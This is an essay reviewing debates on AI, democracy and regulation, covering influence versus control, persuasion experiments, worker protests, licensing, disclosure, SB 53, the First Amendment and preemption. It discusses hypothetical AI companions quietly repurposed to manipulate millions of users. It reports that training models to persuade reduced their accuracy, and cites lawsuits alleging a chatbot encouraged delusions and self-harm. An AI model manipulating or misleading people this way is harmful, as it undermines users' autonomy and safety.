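Cuéllar and Huq reply to the ontological challenge mainly by distinguishing influence from control. In one experiment they cite, Facebook changed the mix of happy and unhappy posts that about 689,000 users saw. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but the difference was about one word in a thousand. Facebook's feed may steer people towards conspiracy theories, but they can still check what they read against other sources.

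Cuéllar and Huq add that nobody has preferences free of social, state or market pressure, so AI's influence on preferences cannot by itself discredit democratic choice. Institutions also sorted people with data before AI. To set up its old-age insurance system, now called Social Security, the American government sent people door to door for information and used punched cards to keep records on millions of workers.

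This is a good answer to the claim that AI has destroyed independent judgement, but a weaker one to the worry about power. A person who is free to look elsewhere may never hear of an option that the main platforms leave out, and governments' long history of classifying people includes a good deal of injustice. The lack of pure preferences also doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. Lazar and Cuéllar make a distinction that the 2022 essay lacks by defining cognitive autonomy as the capacity to shape one's beliefs and actions in ways one would endorse under good conditions for deliberation. Secret manipulation undermines that capacity in a way that a friend's argument usually doesn't.

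### Chatbots, companions and agents

Lazar and Cuéllar agree that earlier fears of mind control were overblown, but they think AI companions could be different. One-way messages such as adverts and propaganda seldom change people's minds. A relationship is more effective, because people trust those they like and want their approval. Human manipulators need months to build that trust with each target, whereas a companion could build it with millions of people at little cost. Someone could even buy a company whose companions people already love and quietly change what the companions are used for. Lazar and Cuéllar say nobody yet knows how well such manipulation would work.

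Experiments have begun to measure how much a chatbot can persuade someone in a single conversation. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than short written messages from the same models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments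 to each person had a much smaller effect.

People's choice of candidate seems harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

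These results support Lazar and Cuéllar's view that conversation persuades better than a one-way message, but not their explanation for it. The participants had no prior relationship with the chatbots, which seem to have persuaded them with many facts and claims rather than through affection. Months with a trusted companion might have a much larger effect, but trying to manipulate people this way in an experiment could be seriously unethical. The evidence so far suggests that chatbots can influence people but not control them. Huq is cautious too, and told Gultasli that few studies link changes in the media to changes in political behaviour, and that their findings are often inconclusive.

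Cuéllar and Huq's argument that people can look elsewhere faces a more serious problem. Lazar and Cuéllar expect agents to become the main way people use digital services. Someone who checks an agent's answer by asking the same agent again has not consulted another source.

Part of Lazar and Cuéllar's answer is to use AI agents to protect people from other agents. A "shield" could warn users that a companion is steering them, and an "advocate" could help them assert their rights against a company or the state. Other agents could choose a person's news according to what that person would want on reflection. Cuéllar and Huq similarly hoped in their 2022 essay that regulation could help people act on second-order preferences, such as wanting to be well informed. But users need agents that work for them, and Lazar and Cuéllar expect most people to use agents owned by the big platforms if present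 trends continue. Changing that would take competition and law, and so would face the same institutional barriers.

### Education and collective action

Cuéllar and Huq's answer to both kinds of barrier is to help more people understand AI systems and act together to change them. They prefer this to Harcourt's advice to hide from surveillance. There is room for education, since Facebook users tend to underestimate how much an algorithm shapes their feed or don't know that it exists. Cuéllar and Huq suggest that schools train pupils to use social media sceptically, though they admit the benefits may come slowly. They also expect local institutions to make better choices about AI when an engaged public pressures them.

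This answer is somewhat circular, because people whose views the platforms have shaped must organise against the platforms, often by using them. They can do so if AI only influences them, so the answer depends on the earlier distinction between influence and control.

The essay's main examples are walkouts, boycotts and go-slows by staff at companies such as Google and Facebook, who have more leverage than most people because they build the systems. Google shows the strength and limits of such protest. In 2018, thousands of its employees objected to a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company then let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

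Employees at Microsoft won a more specific concession in 2025, when they protested against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft fired several of them, but in September it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The protesters had wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military, but it didn't. It is hard to tell how much the protests, rather than the Guardian's report, influenced the decision, and Microsoft remained free to reverse it.

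Cuéllar and Huq also cite a 2020 letter in which about 1,400 mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with police forces on tools such as PredPol. The mathematicians wrote that it was too easy to "create a 'scientific' veneer for racism". The Los Angeles police had already stopped using PredPol that April, citing the cost. The company, by then renamed, closed at the end of 2023, but a competitor took over parts of its business. The boycott may have made predictive policing less respectable, but saying that it brought the company down would be an overstatement.

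People without technical skills can organise too. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* cites teachers in West Virginia, who went on strike in 2018 partly out of anger at a health-tracking app their insurer wanted them to use. They had a union and could close the schools, which gave them power that scattered app users would lack.

Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, explain why lasting organisations matter. They criticise proposals to improve democracy by using AI to run brief discussions among randomly chosen citizens. People usually work out what they want as members of groups, and they accept compromises because they expect to deal with one another again. Their example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, rural groups, 500 childcare centres, and 46 Muslim centres and organisations. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional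 right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while many of its Muslim and Black members supported the ruling. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years negotiating in regular meetings, which built a loyalty that a petition or a single walkout doesn't. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

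Another of their examples is closer to what Cuéllar and Huq have in mind. An American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys had to weight factors such as a patient's age and medical history, and those weights could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families forced their way in. After ten years of argument, they reached a compromise that most could accept. The kidney patients knew who they were and had an urgent reason to stay involved. People claiming unemployment benefit are harder to organise, because they may not know one another and most leave the group when they find a job. A union could keep such a group together for the years it takes to change a system like MiDAS.

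## Who would regulate, and by what means

Even well-organised claimants need a public body that can order a change. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cuéllar and Huq reject the popular idea of giving that job to a single expert agency for AI.

### One regulator or many

Cuéllar and Huq argue that AI can't be left to a single dedicated agency because, like electricity, it is a general-purpose technology used everywhere. A judge who receives a risk score, an agency that pays benefits and an attorney general who investigates a seller all have to deal with it anyway. They add that power in the United States is too scattered for such an agency to work, as they had seen in the patchy response to the pandemic. They also hint at constitutional problems but don't specify them.

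Cuéllar and Huq credit Andrew Tutt with the best version of the opposing case. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed that a federal agency approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. The maker of a self-driving system might have to show that it was as safe per mile as a typical car in 2012, and the agency could approve it for highways only. Tutt pointed out that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. If two agencies regulated it, they might set different standards, and one might not hear what the other learned from a crash. He thought regulation by fifty states would be worse, because companies would face a "checkerboard" of rules and lobbyists can capture state legislatures at least as easily as federal agencies.

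Tutt's example was speculative in 2017, but a hospital, a bank and a benefits office may now all run the same general-purpose model. If that model has a dangerous flaw, it makes little sense for three regulators to look for it separately. Cuéllar and Huq's premise that every institution must deal with AI doesn't rule out a central agency that tests models. But such an agency might not have helped much in Michigan, where it took the US Department of Labor, with its expertise in unemployment insurance, to stop the averaging of quarterly wages.

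The European Union divides the work roughly this way. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

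Tutt also wanted his agency to be politically independent, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could not then dismiss at will. He noted that an appeals court had just found this arrangement unconstitutional, and that a commission might have to replace the director. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* protecting a commission's members looks doubtful too. A president could probably redirect a single AI agency by replacing its leaders. Spreading authority among courts, states and several agencies is slower but makes it harder for one person to take control, which is a better argument for Cuéllar and Huq's position than the ones they give.

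### Licences and bank-style supervision

Two other contributors to the same series want regulators to have stronger powers, whichever body does the regulating. One of them, Frank Pasquale, objects in the Knight Institute's *Licensure as Data Governance* that regulators presume a company's data practices are legal until they suspect otherwise. He would require companies, starting with the largest, to certify that their practices are secure, accurate and fair before they collect or use data.

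One of his examples concerns people who searched for Parkinson's disease on Bing. Many had slight tremors in their mouse movements that only machine learning could detect. People can't realistically disguise how they move a mouse, and an employer or insurer who bought a prediction based on those movements could harm them before they knew it existed. A licensing office could allow medical researchers to make such predictions and bar insurers from doing so.

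Licensing is most attractive for harms like this, which are hard to notice and undo. But the office would have to judge many uses with few experts, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has warned that FDA-style approval could become "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture the regulator.

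Julie Cohen, in the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, prefers continuous supervision, with audits, benchmarks and stress tests borrowed from bank regulation. In a bank stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession and check whether the bank would survive it. For a social media feed, they might put a batch of false stories into a copy of the system and measure how far the stories spread. Cohen would also let regulators limit how strongly a feed optimises for spread, and confiscate the profits companies make by breaking the rules. Fines alone have not worked well, since even the $5 billion Facebook paid in 2019 was about a month's revenue.

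This kind of supervision suits a system that changes after release better than a one-time licence does. It also doesn't require a single regulator, since American banks, for example, have several.

### Disclosing what a system does

Cuéllar and Huq put more weight on a tool that almost any public body could use. They want the law to require benchmarks and disclosure for AI systems, focused on "what they do" and not on "how they work". Few claimants could read a fraud detector's code, but a report on what the detector does would give voters figures they can debate. It might show, for example, that the detector flags 30 of every 1,000 claimants as fraudulent, 18 of them wrongly, whereas the staff it replaced flagged 12, 4 of them wrongly. Cuéllar and Huq also want to know which groups gain or lose power, and they compare this to the rule that agencies justify regulations by their costs and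 benefits.

Such figures are only as reliable as the method used to find errors. If Michigan had counted only successful appeals, MiDAS would have looked much better than it was, because nobody had appealed the tens of thousands of false findings that the agency's later review uncovered. A useful rule would make the agency recheck a random sample of decisions by hand, including uncontested ones. Inspectors would also need to see how the system works, because they couldn't have learned about the averaged wages from an error rate.

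Governments can write the same demands into their contracts. Kapczynski, in her introduction for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes research by Hannah Bloch-Wehba on why governments should make these demands before signing. Freedom of information law covers only records that the government controls, and the companies that sell AI tools often keep the important ones. Michigan could have withheld payment until its contractors had tested MiDAS on old claims whose outcomes the state already knew.

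But Michigan's agency wanted to find more fraud and employ fewer people, so it had little reason to ask for safeguards. The legislature or the federal government would have had to impose them. Purchasing rules also can't cover a system that no government buys, such as Facebook's feed.

### California's report and law

Cuéllar had a chance to put some of these ideas into practice in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill and asked him and two computer scientists, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, for advice on what to do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their most capable models and outsiders check it. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting harm after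 a model's release.

Bommasani and colleagues favour disclosure to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. They cite an index on which the main developers scored an average of 34 percent for openness about training data but only 15 percent for openness about their models' effects in use, which Cuéllar and Huq most wanted the public to see.

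Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after the final version of the advice. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the law's main requirements. Developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million.

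SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It doesn't require an outside audit, and large developers write the frameworks they must then follow. The attorney general can still act when a developer breaks its own promises, which gives company rules some public force. But the law mainly regulates the makers of the most powerful models, whereas the 2022 essay was about the institutions that use AI. SB 53 wouldn't cover a program like MiDAS, which can ruin thousands of people without causing what the law counts as a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

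### Fines for a polluted feed

For social media, Cuéllar and Huq suggest a legal limit on the total amount of misinformation or hate speech on a platform, with fines for companies that exceed it. No official would order a company to remove any particular post. Cuéllar and Huq hope this would serve many users' second-order preference to be well informed.

Somebody still has to decide which posts are false. In February 2021, Facebook began to remove claims that the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after scientists and the American government had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. A regulator counting misinformation that spring would also have had to decide whether to count those claims as false.

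The fines would also give platforms a reason to remove lawful speech. Suppose users write 100,000 posts about an election, 2,000 of which are false, and the limit on false posts is 1 percent. The company's detector flags 60 percent of the false posts and 3 percent of the true ones. If the company removes everything flagged, it removes 1,200 false posts and 2,940 true ones. The 800 false posts it misses are about 0.8 percent of what remains, so it pays nothing, and the fine gives it no reason to restore the true posts.

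A separate penalty for wrongful removals would help, though someone would also have to judge which removals were wrongful. The company might also carry less news. In 2023, Meta blocked news on its platforms in Canada in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers.

### What the First Amendment allows

Cuéllar and Huq write that platforms' First Amendment interests in curating their feeds will "often be weak", but they concede in a note that their proposal is in tension with a strong view of those rights. Kapczynski was already less hopeful in 2021, when she wrote in her introduction for the Knight First Amendment Institute that free speech protections make it "impossible or difficult" to regulate platforms' filtering decisions directly.

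The Supreme Court has since moved closer to Kapczynski's view. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but five justices agreed that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a balance of views it prefers. Cuéllar and Huq want platforms to carry less of certain kinds of speech, while Florida and Texas wanted them to carry more, but in both cases the government would be changing the mix of speech on the platform.

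A fine based on false or hateful posts depends on what people say, and American courts strike down most laws of that type. Much false or hateful speech is legal in the United States. But the majority in *Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. That might help defend a law about how feeds maximise engagement, but probably not a law that counts false posts.

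Later rulings support the same conclusion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Cuéllar and Huq's disclosure rules are therefore legally safer if they require plain numbers rather than a company's position on disputed terms. In 2025 the same court let most of a California law on addictive feeds for children go ahead, because the platforms' trade association hadn't shown that such feeds are generally expressive.

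States face a further obstacle in Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post and that only Congress can amend. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that required platforms to remove certain election deepfakes.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what Cuéllar and Huq proposed. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and breaches can bring fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. It doesn't set a permitted amount of misinformation. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for its misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers' access to data. A separate inquiry into X's handling of illegal content and disinformation remained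 open. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

The Commission, which is not bound by the First Amendment, also made faster progress on design and disclosure than on disinformation. Cohen's limits on optimising for spread look more likely to improve the feed than a quota for false posts.

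### Smart watches and the FDA

Cuéllar and Huq chose medical wearables as their other case because the law already covers them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and people injured by a device can sue its maker under state law. A debate about whether to regulate AI "from the ground up" therefore overlooks existing rules. Cuéllar and Huq also thought the FDA would find it hard to justify exempting a vast class of such products merely to encourage innovation.

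In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress had already excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has since become more permissive about wearables too. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. But under guidance the agency issued in January 2026, a wearable can estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the estimate is solely for wellness and the product meets other conditions, such as making no claim to diagnose disease.

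Much therefore depends on how the company describes its product. A man who sees a reassuring number every morning may stop taking his blood pressure tablets, even if the company never mentions hypertension. A regulator who followed Cuéllar and Huq's advice to examine the whole system, including how people use it, would test for that. Cuéllar and Huq acknowledge in a note that some makers call their products educational tools to avoid the FDA.

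If the man had a stroke, he could sue, though he might struggle to prove that the watch caused it. His position could be better because the FDA never reviewed the feature. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the agency's strictest form of approval protects a maker from many injury claims under state law, and a wellness product doesn't have that protection.

Cuéllar and Huq also warn that a watch can record how a particular news story changes someone's heartbeat, and that a company or government could use that knowledge to persuade or control people. The FDA and injury law do little about this danger. The FDA mainly evaluates whether a device is safe and effective, and courts usually require evidence of an injury, so privacy law would have to address it.

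### Preemption and the states

Congress can also preempt, or displace, state law. Cuéllar and Huq warned that preempting injury claims for the sake of consistency would change companies' incentives and move risks onto other people. They wanted to leave states room for "democratic experimentation".

Congress has come close to limiting states' room to regulate AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't displace those laws by itself.

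In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that for three years the bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

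Senators were negotiating a stronger bill by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Congress had not passed either proposal at that point.

The House wording would probably suspend much of SB 53, which regulates developers, but might let a state regulate how its own agencies use a fraud detector. A rule about what a feed may optimise is harder to classify, because engineers choose the goal during development but the harm comes in use. The Senate draft offers more in exchange for preemption, since a power to block dangerous models could protect people in every state. But the draft would also leave those people with fewer alternatives if a president used that power badly or not at all.

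Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

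States have long been able to sue companies that mislead the public about a product's safety, even without an AI statute. An attorney general also acts for everyone in the state, so such a suit can seek changes to the product that a single user's claim might not. But these suits come after people have been hurt, and courts may take years to decide them. A federal ban on state AI laws might not affect these suits if it covered only laws about developing models, while a broader ban could give OpenAI a new defence.
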